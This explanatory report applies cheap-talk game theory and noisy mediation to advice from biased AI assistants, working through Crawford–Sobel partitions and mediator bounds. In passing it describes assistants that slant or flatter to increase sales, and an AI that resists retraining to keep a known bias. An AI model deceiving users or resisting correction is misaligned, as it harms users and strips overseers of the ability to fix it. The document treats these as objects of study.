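# When Adding an Intermediary Improves Truthful Communication Between AI and Users

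## Why a biased adviser and a wary listener lose information

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies advice when the adviser knows a fact, the listener has to act on it, and the two would choose different actions. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with lobbyists, consultants and financial advisers in mind, and it now arises with AI assistants too. One surprising result is that a go-between who passes messages on imperfectly can leave both parties better off than if they talked directly. The explanation starts with what goes wrong in direct talk.

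Suppose a shopping assistant knows how well a product suits a particular user and gains a little if the user buys more. It doesn't benefit if the user buys far too much and returns it all, so its ideal purchase is only slightly larger than the one that is best for the user. If the user knows this, how much can the assistant still credibly tell them?

The *sender*, here the assistant, has the information. The *receiver*, here the user, reads the sender's message and acts on it. The *state* is the fact the sender knows and the receiver needs. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Their conversation is *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

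Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that messages with no direct effect on anyone's payoff can still matter a great deal, because people respond to them and the responses have consequences. In their example, an employer must decide whether to give a worker, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says. The shopping assistant falls somewhere between these two cases because its interests only partly match the shopper's.

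An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, in which neither gains by changing its strategy alone. The receiver interprets each message knowing how the sender chooses messages. One equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*, always exists but conveys no information. The sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows, so the receiver is right to ignore them, and because the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to make them informative.

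### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, 0 means the product is no good to the user and 1 means it is ideal. The sender (the assistant) sees ω and sends one message. The receiver (the user) then picks an action a, such as how much to buy. The receiver's loss is (a − ω)² and the sender's is (a − ω − b)², so the receiver wants a to equal ω and the sender wants it to equal ω + b. Both know b. Because the losses are squared, large misses hurt far more than small ones, so even an assistant that wants the user to buy extra doesn't want them to buy far too much. From here on, *loss* alone means the receiver's expected squared error, E[(a − ω)²].

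Suppose the user expects the assistant to report the state ω exactly and believes what it says. If ω is 0.3 and the bias b is 0.2, the assistant wants an action of 0.5, so it reports 0.5. If the user anticipates this and subtracts 0.2 from every report, the assistant reports 0.7 instead. Farrell and Rabin give the general rule that a sender facing a discount of c inflates by b + c, so no discount is large enough to cancel the inflation.

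*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) game theory course at MIT gives a small example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias b of 3/16. At state 0, honesty leads to an action 3/16 away from the one the sender wants. Claiming 1/4 reduces the gap to 1/16, so the sender lies. If b is below 1/8, the same lie overshoots and leaves the sender further from its goal than honesty would. Full honesty then survives because the sender has no smaller lie available, whereas a continuous state always allows one.

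The solution is to make small lies impossible. Farrell and Rabin note that the pessimistic argument assumes meaningful talk must be precise. If the receiver instead only ever draws one of a few broad conclusions, each available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the sender.

### Intervals that grow by 4b

Sobel and Crawford showed that every equilibrium has this coarse form. The sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval holds the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired them; the theorem stands.)

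The lengths of the intervals follow from one condition. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the lower one of length ℓ and the upper one of length ℓ′. A receiver who learns only the interval does best to act on its midpoint, which is t − ℓ/2 for the lower interval and t + ℓ′/2 for the upper. Now consider a sender whose state is exactly t. It has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of t would switch and the boundary would move. Its preferred action is t + b, which lies ℓ/2 + b above the lower midpoint and ℓ′/2 − b below the upper one. Setting the two distances equal gives

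ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, so the adviser describes low states fairly precisely and high states only roughly. This matches common sense, since it is easy to believe a salesperson on commission who advises against buying.

The lengths must also add up to 1. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ₁, that means Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

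Since ℓ₁ must be positive, N can be any whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest such N falls as b rises. Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state lands in that interval with probability ℓ, so the total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact partitions at several levels of bias to score language models against them, and *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) calculates them for b = 0.1. The remaining rows follow from the same formulas.

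| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Interval lengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100, 0.900 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.2 the assistant can credibly say only that the state is below 0.1, in which case the user acts on 0.05, or that it is above 0.1, in which case the user acts on 0.55. When the state is exactly 0.1, the assistant would like an action of 0.3, which is 0.25 from either, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The user learns when the product is nearly worthless to them and otherwise learns almost nothing. The loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608, compared with 1/12 = 0.0833 with no information. A conflict of interest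 equal to a fifth of the scale therefore removes nearly three quarters of the benefit that advice could have provided.

### Who pays for the lost information

The assistant also loses when the user gets less information. In this model the assistant's expected loss is always the user's expected loss plus b², which comes to 0.1008 at b = 0.2. If the assistant told the whole truth and the user believed it, the assistant's loss would be b² alone, or 0.04. Averaged over all the states, the assistant would be better off with honesty and trust, but it can't reach that outcome because in each particular state it would rather slant its report.

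The sender lacks *commitment*, the ability to fix a rule in advance and be believed to follow it. In the benchmark called *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender has this ability and commits, before learning the state, to how its messages will depend on it. In the model above, a committed sender would choose complete honesty, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) observe in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. But commitment does not always lead to honesty. In one of Wolitzky's examples, with two possible states and a sender that simply wants the highest action, the sender does best by committing to pass off the worse state as the better one a third of the time.

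It is debatable whether cheap talk or persuasion is the better benchmark for an AI assistant. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk because, they argue, an assistant answers after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. Commitment requires the receiver to believe in the sender's rule, and an ordinary user cannot inspect the rule a deployed model follows, even though the model is a fixed program and its rule is in a sense already set. A credible outside audit would bring the situation somewhat closer to persuasion.

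The table lists only the best case. Wherever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so do equilibria with fewer, down to babbling. Sobel and Crawford favoured the one with the most intervals because both parties prefer it before the sender learns the state. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd between people who share a language and have no conflict of interest. Wolitzky sets out a more formal argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, that a sender at the lowest state should be able to reveal it, since nobody suspects an upward-biased adviser of understating the state. An equilibrium fails this test if that sender would rather reveal the state than accept the equilibrium outcome. At b = 0.2, babbling fails because a receiver who ignores all messages picks 0.5, while a sender at state 0 wants 0.2 and would rather reveal the state and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because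 it gives the same sender 0.05, which it prefers to 0. Real parties may not find the best equilibrium, but it is the fair one to compare with a mediator.

At b = 0.25, even a two-interval equilibrium is impossible, because the intervals would have to differ in length by 4b = 1, which is the whole scale. From there on, the only equilibrium of *direct talk* (one round of cheap talk with nothing between the adviser and the listener) is babbling. The two sides' interests are still fairly close, and both would gain from some communication, but neither can bring it about through direct talk.

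The collapse depends on the adviser having only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller earns the same from either of two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from praise of one good on its own, but the seller can credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are. If one good paid a slightly higher commission, the seller would presumably always recommend it.

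### Truthful senders and informed receivers

The two-interval equilibrium loses information even though nobody needs to lie. The assistant can truthfully say "the state is somewhere above 0.1". Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments that shares its title with the 1982 paper, note that every equilibrium of the model has a truthful version in which the sender names the interval containing the state. Conversely, a sender that always adds 0.2 to the true number is not truthful, but a receiver who knows this can subtract 0.2 and recover the true number.

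A sender is *truthful* if it reports what it knows, and communication is *informative* if the receiver's belief tracks the state. The difference is clearest when a third party stands between them. A *mediator* takes the sender's report and sends the receiver a message by a rule that both sides know in advance. (An intermediary that has its own aims and chooses what to pass on is a *strategic mediator*, which requires a different analysis.) In Goltsman and colleagues' model, the sender privately reports the state to the mediator, the mediator recommends an action, and the receiver is free to disregard the recommendation. By the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, they can consider only rules under which the sender does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by lying (the *truth-telling constraint*) and the receiver does best by following the advice. An outcome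 that satisfies both conditions is a *communication equilibrium*.

Under such a rule the sender tells the mediator the exact state, but the receiver never sees it. The best rule coarsens the report and then adds random noise. This *garbling* still lowers the loss at b = 0.2 from 0.0608 under direct talk to b(1 − b)/3 = 0.0533. Someone auditing the assistant's reports to the mediator would find them all honest, even though the user receives only a garbled message, so an assistant's truthfulness can't be used to measure how much its users learn.

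### Where an assistant's bias might come from

The obvious source of b is an incentive to sell. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also mention recommenders that do better when people stay engaged, agents that bargain for concessions, and platform assistants trained on goals that only partly match the user's welfare. Training that rewards answers users rate highly could also create bias, since an assistant may lean towards telling people that their business plan is better than it is. A constant b describes this bias only crudely, because the pull towards flattery presumably depends on what the user hopes to hear.

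The model also assumes a strategic sender, one that works out how the receiver will respond and picks its message accordingly. An assistant can be biased by training without doing this. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the sycophantic and deceptive behaviour of current frontier models "arguably evidence of strategic behaviour". The hedge seems right, because a trained habit of flattery could produce the same transcripts without any calculation. Even people fit the assumption imperfectly. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found *over-revelation* in language models, which disclosed more than any equilibrium of direct talk allows. Whether a given assistant behaves like the sender in the model therefore needs to be tested.

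The institute also points out that, unlike in the textbook case, developers can change an AI sender's preferences by retraining it. Where retraining works, it is a better remedy than a mediator. Cutting b from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly halves the loss in the table, a far larger reduction than the best mediator achieves at b = 0.2. But a system that is aware it is being trained may act to avoid modification, which could leave its developers with a bias they know about but can't remove.

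Suppose the receiver knows that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive it. AISI asks whether anyone can design a mechanism that makes it optimal for the AI to send more information, for example by limiting the form its messages may take. AISI also asks how far the answer depends on the theory's simplifications, such as a single dimension and players who make no errors.

In the Crawford–Sobel model, limiting which messages the sender may use is not enough by itself to improve communication. Any equilibrium possible with a shorter list of messages is also possible without the limit, because the sender can choose to use only those messages. Goltsman and colleagues make the same point about mediators. A mediator that only relays or censors messages does not help, since the sender could do the censoring itself. A useful mechanism must change the message in a way the sender cannot alone, and their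 solution uses randomness to do this.

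## How garbling a message can make it more informative

The best-known example of useful randomness is a messenger pigeon that gets lost half the time. Myerson (1994), in *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility*, has a sender who knows whether the state is A or B, each equally likely, and who can communicate only by releasing a pigeon or keeping it at home. The receiver then picks X, Y or Z. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs, with the sender's first in each pair:

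| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

A receiver who knows nothing picks Y, because Y is worth 2 in either state and X and Z are each worth 1.5 on average. The sender then gets 1 on average.

Suppose a released pigeon always arrives, and the sender releases it only in state A. The receiver picks X if it sees the pigeon and Z otherwise. But in state B the sender gets 0 from Z and would get 1 from X, so it releases the pigeon in state B as well. The receiver then learns nothing from seeing the pigeon and goes back to Y. Letting the sender release the pigeon only some of the time doesn't solve this problem.

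Now suppose half the pigeons get lost, and the sender again releases one only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and picks X. If nothing arrives, either the state is B (probability 1/2) or the state is A and the pigeon got lost (probability 1/4), so the chance of A is 1/3. Y and Z are then each worth 2 to the receiver and X is worth 1, so the receiver is willing to pick Y. In state B the sender gets 2 by keeping the pigeon and would average 1.5 by releasing it. In state A it averages 1 by releasing the pigeon and would get 0 by keeping it. Neither side gains by deviating, and both do better than before. The sender's average payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

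The noise helps by changing what silence means. With a reliable pigeon, silence reveals state B and leads to Z, which the sender wants to avoid. If the pigeon is unreliable, silence could also mean it got lost, so the receiver stays with Y, the sender's favourite action in state B. A loss rate of one half is also the best one for this plan (own calculation). If fewer pigeons got lost, silence would be strong enough evidence of B for the receiver to switch to Z, and the sender would start releasing pigeons in state B again. If more got lost, the plan would still work, but the receiver would pick X less often and both would be worse off.

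The idea predates the pigeon example. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) cites a 1985 paper by Françoise Forges with a game in which direct talk cannot influence the receiver, but a mediator can make both sides better off. In *Games with incomplete information* (2019), Forges recalls that she was working on infinitely repeated games at the time and originally called the solution a "noisy channel" equilibrium.

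### A game with five actions

An example in *Mediated Talk* shows more clearly what a mediator can do and for whom. It has two equally likely states, s1 and s2, and five actions. The sender's payoff is again listed first.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State s1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 | 2, 7 |
| State s2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 | 2, 7 |

If the receiver gives s1 a probability of at least 4/5, it picks a1. Between 3/5 and 4/5 it picks the more cautious a3, and near 1/2 it picks the safe action a5. For the same probabilities of s2, it picks a2 instead of a1 and a4 instead of a3. The sender wants the receiver to think the true state is more likely without becoming certain of it, because in state s1 the sender gets 5 from a3 and nothing from a1.

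Full honesty therefore fails, because in s1 the truth leads to a1 and a payoff of 0, while a lie leads to a2 and a payoff of 1. If the sender instead deliberately named the true state only two times in three, the receiver would lean toward the true state, and both would gain. But once the receiver responds this way, the sender does strictly better by naming the true state every time. The receiver would notice, become certain of the state, and switch to a1.

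A mediator can do the randomising for the sender. In *Mediated Talk* the mediator passes on the sender's message with probability 1/3 and otherwise flips a coin to choose between the two messages, so the receiver gets the message the sender sent with probability 2/3. The sender then has no reason to misreport. In s1, if it tells the truth, it gets 5 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, which averages 13/3, compared with 11/3 if it lies.

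The table compares this rule with the alternatives. *Mediated Talk* gives both the payoffs without talk and the rule in the third row. The remaining figures and rules are this report's own calculations from the paper's payoffs.

| Arrangement | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 2 | 7 |
| Direct talk with mixing | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 8 |
| Mediator in *Mediated Talk* | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 | 22/3 ≈ 7.33 |
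| Best mediator for the sender | 23/5 = 4.60 | 8 |
| Best mediator for the receiver | 23/11 ≈ 2.09 | 100/11 ≈ 9.09 |

Direct talk can still convey some information. In one equilibrium, the sender names the true state four times in five, which leaves the receiver indifferent between the bold action and the cautious one. The receiver then takes the cautious action a third of the time. This gives the sender 5/3 from either message, so it is willing to randomize between them. This is the only informative outcome of direct talk in this game, yet the sender would be better off if the two could not talk at all.

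Compared with this equilibrium, the mediator in *Mediated Talk* more than doubles the sender's payoff but lowers the receiver's from 8 to 7.33. It also adds more noise than necessary. If it delivered the right message four times in five instead of two times in three, the receiver would still be willing to take the cautious action, and both would get more. The sender's payoff would then be the highest possible under any mediator, and the receiver's would be the same as under direct talk.

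A mediator working for the receiver would want to recommend a1 in s1 as often as possible while keeping the sender honest. In s1, lying would raise the sender's payoff by 1 when honesty would have led to a1, lower it by 2 when honesty would have led to a3, and raise it by 2 when honesty would have led to a4, the wrong cautious action. To keep the sender honest, the probability of a1 can be at most twice the amount by which the probability of a3 exceeds that of a4. The receiver must also be willing to follow a recommendation of a3 rather than take a1, so the mediator must recommend a3 in the wrong state at least a quarter as often as in the right one. Because the two states mirror each other, the mediator must therefore recommend a4 in s1 at least a quarter as often as a3.

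When both limits are reached, the mediator in s1 recommends a1 with probability 6/11, a3 with probability 4/11 and a4 with probability 1/11. In s2, its recommendations are the mirror image. The sender's expected payoff is 23/11 whether or not it lies, so it has no reason to lie. The receiver learns the state for certain more than half the time, and its average payoff is 100/11.

Both of these mediators leave the sender and the receiver better off than silence, but the choice of rule determines which of them gains more. The sender's rule raises the sender's payoff by 2.6 and the receiver's by 1. The receiver's rule raises the sender's payoff by only 0.09 and the receiver's by 2.09.

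### Finding the best mediator

The receiver cannot beat 100/11 with a more elaborate arrangement, such as several rounds of talk, two mediators in a row, or a channel that loses some messages and scrambles others. This follows from the revelation principle. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, state in general form that whatever players can achieve in equilibrium by adding any kind of communication to a game, they can also achieve with a mediator who privately asks each player for its information and then privately recommends an action to each.

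A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of any communication arrangement, however complicated, by simulating it. The mediator asks the sender for the state, works out what the sender would have said in that state, runs the messages through the same noise, and works out how the receiver would have responded. It then recommends that response to the receiver. If the sender could gain by lying to the mediator, it could have gained in the original arrangement by behaving as if the state were different. If the receiver could gain by disobeying the recommendation, it could have gained originally by responding differently. The original equilibrium rules out both gains, so honesty and obedience are also an equilibrium, with the same outcome.

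The pigeon is equivalent to a mediator who recommends X or Y with equal probability on hearing "A" and always recommends Y on hearing "B".

This turns the search for the best mediator into a routine calculation. Write μ(a|s) for the probability of recommending action a after a report of state s, and π(s) for the prior probability of s. Let u and v be the payoffs of the sender and the receiver. A rule is a communication equilibrium if it meets two sets of conditions. The truth-telling constraint, for every true state s and false report s′, is

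Σₐ μ(a|s) u(a, s) ≥ Σₐ μ(a|s′) u(a, s),

and the receiver's obedience, for every recommended action a and alternative a′, requires

Σₛ π(s) μ(a|s) [v(a, s) − v(a′, s)] ≥ 0.

In both the constraints and the expected payoffs, the unknowns μ(a|s) are only multiplied by known numbers and added together. Finding the best rule in a game with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The five-action game has ten unknown probabilities, two truth-telling constraints and twenty obedience constraints. Direct talk is harder to solve because the sender's and receiver's strategies are both unknown and are multiplied together.

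The program's objective depends on how we weigh the sender's payoff against the receiver's. Myerson shows in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that, in games without private information, a mediated plan is efficient exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the players' payoffs, with positive weights, subject to obedience. The same approach works with private information once the truth-telling constraint is added. In the five-action game, putting all the weight on either the sender or the receiver gives the last two rows of the table, and the dual of the linear program confirms that no rule does better for either.

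In *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, Corrao and Dai (2023) use linear programming to study a sender that cares only about the receiver's beliefs and actions, not about the state itself. They find that here too, a mediator that doesn't randomise adds nothing to cheap talk.

Forges works through an example of this kind, due to Andrés Salamanca, that also includes Bayesian persuasion. The state is 1 with probability 2/5 and 2 otherwise. The receiver has four actions, worth 2, 0, 3 and 1 to the sender in either state. The receiver prefers the first when confident of state 2, the fourth when confident of state 1, and the second or third when less certain.

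| Arrangement | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 3.6 |
| Cheap talk | 2 | 3.8 |
| Mediator | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 2.8 | 3.8 |

(Forges prints 59/15, about 3.93, for the receiver under cheap talk, but the payoffs in the example give 57/15, which is 3.8.)

The mediator recommends the third action, the sender's favourite, three quarters of the time after a report of state 1 and half the time after a report of state 2. Otherwise it recommends the receiver's ideal action, which is the fourth in state 1 and the first in state 2. The sender expects a payoff of 2.5 from either report. Under persuasion, the sender can commit and faces no truth-telling constraint, so it gets 2.8 and the receiver falls back to 3.8. The receiver is therefore better off when the sender must use a mediator than when it can commit. This isn't true of every game. In the five-action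 game, the sender's best mediator already gives it as much as commitment would, because the truth-telling constraint does not bind.

### Noise on a continuous scale

The pigeon example and the five-action game both have payoffs chosen to make the point. The Crawford–Sobel model is a harder test, because nobody designed it with mediators in mind. When the shopping assistant's bias reaches b = 1/4, direct talk stops conveying information, and the user's loss is 1/12, the same as with no advice.

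In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues add errors to this model. With some probability, the receiver sees a random message instead of the one the sender chose, without knowing it. At b = 1/4, their formulas give a best error rate of 1/10 and a best dividing line between low and high states of 1/6. The steps below check that this is an equilibrium (own calculation).

The assistant says "low" if the state is below 1/6 and "high" if it is above. Suppose for now that every error produces "low". Then "low" always arrives unchanged, while "high" arrives unchanged nine times in ten and otherwise becomes "low".

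A user who reads "high" knows that the state lies between 1/6 and 1, and acts on the midpoint, 7/12. A user who reads "low" has to allow for two possibilities. In 1/6 of all cases the state really is low, with an average of 1/12. In another 1/12 of all cases (a tenth of the remaining 5/6) the state is high and the message went wrong, and there the average is 7/12. The user acts on the overall average:

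(1/6 × 1/12 + 1/12 × 7/12) / (1/6 + 1/12) = 1/4.

The assistant would stick to its rule. At the dividing line, ω = 1/6, its ideal action is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, which is halfway between 1/4 and 7/12, so it is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers "high" above the line and "low" below it. The risk of an error does not affect the choice, because a "high" that goes wrong leads to the same action as "low".

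The user chooses action 1/4 with probability 1/4 and action 7/12 with probability 3/4, so the variance of its actions is 1/48. Because the user always acts on its best estimate, its expected loss is the variance of the state minus the variance of its actions. This loss falls from 1/12 to 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16, and the assistant's expected loss falls by the same amount.

Without errors, a user who read "low" would act on 1/12. An assistant at the dividing line would then choose between 1/12 and 7/12. It wants 5/12, which is closer to 7/12, so it would say "high", and so would an assistant slightly below the line. The same thing happens wherever the line is drawn, so the line moves down to 0. Errors prevent this by raising the action that follows "low" to 1/4, so an assistant that wants the user to buy more loses less by admitting to a low state.

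Blume and colleagues break the overall change in loss into three effects, calculated here for b = 1/4 (own calculation). If the assistant divided the states at 1/6 and no errors occurred, the loss would fall from 0.0833 to 0.0486, which they call the strategic effect. If errors occurred and the user could recognise them, the loss would be 0.0521. Because the user cannot recognise them, it has to hedge whenever it reads "low", and the loss rises to 0.0625. The strategic effect is larger than the other two combined.

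### Why it matters which message the errors produce

The calculation assumed that every error comes out as "low". In *Noisy talk*, errors are random draws from all possible messages, but the sender can choose its messages so that the assumption still nearly holds. It always sends one particular message in high states and picks at random from all the others in low states. Because there is a continuum of messages, a random error almost never hits the one reserved for high states, so the receiver reads nearly every error as "low". The pigeon's owner gets the same effect by sending nothing in low states, over a channel that sometimes loses messages.

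Without noise, this coding would make no difference as long as the two groups used different messages. With noise, it can determine whether communication is possible at all. If b is still 1/4 and the error rate 1/10, but errors are split evenly between "low" and "high", the dividing line moves down to about 0.13 and the loss is 0.0650, which is better than silence but worse than 0.0625. If every error came out as "high", a "low" would prove that the state was low, the line would fall to 0 as it does without noise, and the user would learn nothing (own calculations).

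A smaller bias calls for much less noise. Blume and colleagues give the example of b = 1/10, where direct talk supports two intervals and a loss of 0.0308. With one error in 126 messages, three intervals become possible, divided at 0.04 and 0.32. The receiver then takes action 0.10, 0.18 or 0.66, and the loss falls to 0.0300. Too much noise at this bias would do more harm than good. Between b = 1/4 and b = 1/2, by contrast, any error rate below 100 per cent allows an equilibrium that beats direct talk, because direct talk conveys no information there for noise to destroy.

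*Noisy talk* reports that noise can help both sides even when losses grow only in proportion to the distance from the ideal action, so the result doesn't depend on squared losses. Squared losses do help, because they make both sides wary of large misses. A wary receiver stays closer to the middle, which gives the sender less reason to exaggerate.

### The most a mediator can achieve

A mediator could follow any rule, not just one that adds random errors. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for b up to 1/2, no rule brings the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3. By the revelation principle, this limit also applies to every other way the sender and receiver could communicate.

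The proof combines the two conditions for a communication equilibrium. One of them, obedience, means that each recommended action equals the average state given that recommendation. The loss is therefore 1/12 − V, where V is the variance of the recommended actions, and the covariance between action and state is also V.

For truth-telling, let c(ω) be the sender's expected loss in state ω and ā(ω) the average action there. Because an honest report is the sender's best choice in every state, c changes with ω at the rate −2(ā(ω) − ω − b). Adding up these changes from state 0 and averaging over all states gives an expected loss for the sender of c(0) − 1/6 + 2V + b. But the sender's expected loss is also the receiver's plus b², or 1/12 − V + b². Setting the two equal and solving for V gives

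loss = b(1 − b)/3 + c(0)/3.

Since c(0) cannot be negative, the first term is the lower limit on the loss. A mediator's rule reaches this limit exactly when a sender in the lowest state always gets the action it wants, b. The noisy channel at b = 1/4 meets this condition, since "low" leads to an action of 1/4, and its loss of 1/16 equals b(1 − b)/3. *Noisy talk* shows that the right amount of noise reaches the limit at every bias below 1/2. Other rules reach it too, and any random mixture of two optimal rules is also optimal.

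The equation applies to direct talk as well, so it also gives the size of the gain (own calculation). With N intervals, the lowest has length ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. A sender in state 0 gets the midpoint of that interval, ℓ₁/2, and wants b. The difference b − ℓ₁/2 simplifies to N(b − 1/(2N²)). Squaring it gives c(0), and dividing by 3 gives the amount by which the best mediator improves on an N-interval equilibrium:

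gain = (N²/3) × (b − 1/(2N²))².

The table uses the largest N that direct talk allows at each bias. The last column gives the error rate at which a noisy channel reaches the limit, using the formula in *Noisy talk*. The figures were calculated for this report.

| Bias b | Intervals in direct talk | Loss, direct talk | Loss, best mediator | Reduction in loss | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
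| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 12% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 16% | 13.5% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0 | none helps |

The gain from mediation rises and falls as the bias b grows. It is zero at b = 1/2, 1/8, 1/18 and all other values of the form 1/(2N²), because there direct talk already gives the lowest sender exactly what it wants. At b = 1/8, for example, the lower interval runs from 0 to 1/4 and its midpoint is 1/8. Between the zeros, the gain peaks where direct talk is about to lose an interval. At these peaks, the best mediator removes a quarter of the loss (b = 1/4), 8 per cent (b = 1/12) and 4 per cent (b = 1/24). A mediator helps little when the bias is small, because direct talk already works fairly well.

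When the assistant's bias is b = 0.2, adding the best mediator helps the user about as much as cutting the bias to 0.18 and letting the two talk directly.

These figures assume that the bias is the same in every state. *The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) shows that how the bias varies across states matters as well as its size. If the bias grows steadily with the state and is zero in some state, a single round of direct talk can be as good for the receiver as any mediator, however large the average bias.

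## When no mediator can help

When the bias b is constant, a mediator cannot improve on direct talk at the few values of b where direct talk already gives a sender in the lowest state the action it wants. For much the same reason, a mediator never makes the receiver better off than direct talk does in the class of games that Alonso and Rantakari describe.

Suppose the assistant's ideal purchase is a third larger than the user's, so its bias in state ω is ω/3. If the product is worthless (ω = 0), both want no purchase. Direct talk then has an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, in which the assistant says whether the state is above 1/3, between 1/9 and 1/3, between 1/27 and 1/9, and so on. At the boundary ω = 1/3, the assistant wants an action of 4/9, halfway between the midpoints of the two adjacent intervals, 2/9 and 2/3. The other boundaries work the same way. Because the intervals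 shrink to nothing near 0, an assistant in state 0 gets exactly the action it wants, and no mediator can do better for the user.

The user's loss in this example is 1/39, or 0.0256, and the average bias is 1/6. If the bias were 1/6 in every state, the loss would be 0.0486 with direct talk and 0.0463 with the best mediator (own calculations). Concentrating the same average bias in the high states cuts the loss by almost half, and no mediator can reduce it further.

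The result requires squared losses and a bias that is zero in some state. When all states are equally likely, the bias must also grow linearly with the state. If the assistant and user agree at a state in the middle of the range, the argument applies separately to the states above and below it. An assistant that exaggerates in proportion to the product's quality would meet these conditions, but one that earns something from every sale, however bad the product, would not.

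### Users who can only say yes or no

A mediator is also useless when the user has only two options, such as buying or not buying, and the assistant knows how the user would act on any belief.

Let q(s) be the probability that the mediator recommends buying after a report of state s. With only two actions, the assistant cares about nothing else. In a state where it wants a sale, it sends whichever report makes q highest, and in a state where it doesn't, it sends whichever makes q lowest. An honest rule can therefore have only two levels, q₊ for the states in which the assistant wants a sale and q₋ for the others. (States in which the assistant doesn't care can go with either group.)

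Compared with never buying, the user's expected gain is q₊D₊ + q₋D₋. D₊ is the probability-weighted sum of the user's gains from buying in the states where the assistant wants a sale, and D₋ is the same sum for the other states. One of three policies always maximizes this expression: never buying, always buying, or buying exactly when the assistant wants a sale. The first two require no communication. The third is best for the user only if D₊ is positive and D₋ is negative, and in that case the user would act on a plain "buy" or "don't buy" from the assistant.

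The assistant can't gain from a mediator either. If we raise q₊ to 1 and lower q₋ to 0 in any informative rule that the user would follow, the user would still follow it, and the assistant would like it at least as much. The new rule doesn't need a mediator (own calculation).

Without the safe action Y in the pigeon example, the sender prefers X in both states, so no loss rate can make the pigeon informative. The noise worked because it led a doubtful receiver to hedge by choosing Y, and a receiver with only two actions cannot hedge.

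A mediator can still benefit somebody outside the conversation. Suppose a product suits one user in three, and a user gains 1 from buying a suitable product and loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one. The assistant dislikes returns, so it also wants a sale only if the product fits. If they communicate directly, the assistant reports honestly, the user buys only when the product fits, and the user's expected gain is 1/3. Suppose instead that a platform that earns a fee on every sale controls the channel between them. It could recommend buying whenever the assistant reports a good fit and half the time when the assistant reports a bad one. The assistant would still report honestly, and the user would be just willing to follow a recommendation to buy, because the odds that the product fits would be even. Sales would double, and the user's expected gain would fall to zero (own calculation).

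### Assistants that want the same thing in every state

The shopping assistant in the main model wants a larger purchase when the product is better, so it shares some of the user's interest in the truth. Many sellers only want the sale, whatever the product's quality. Corrao and Dai (2026) study senders of this kind in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*.

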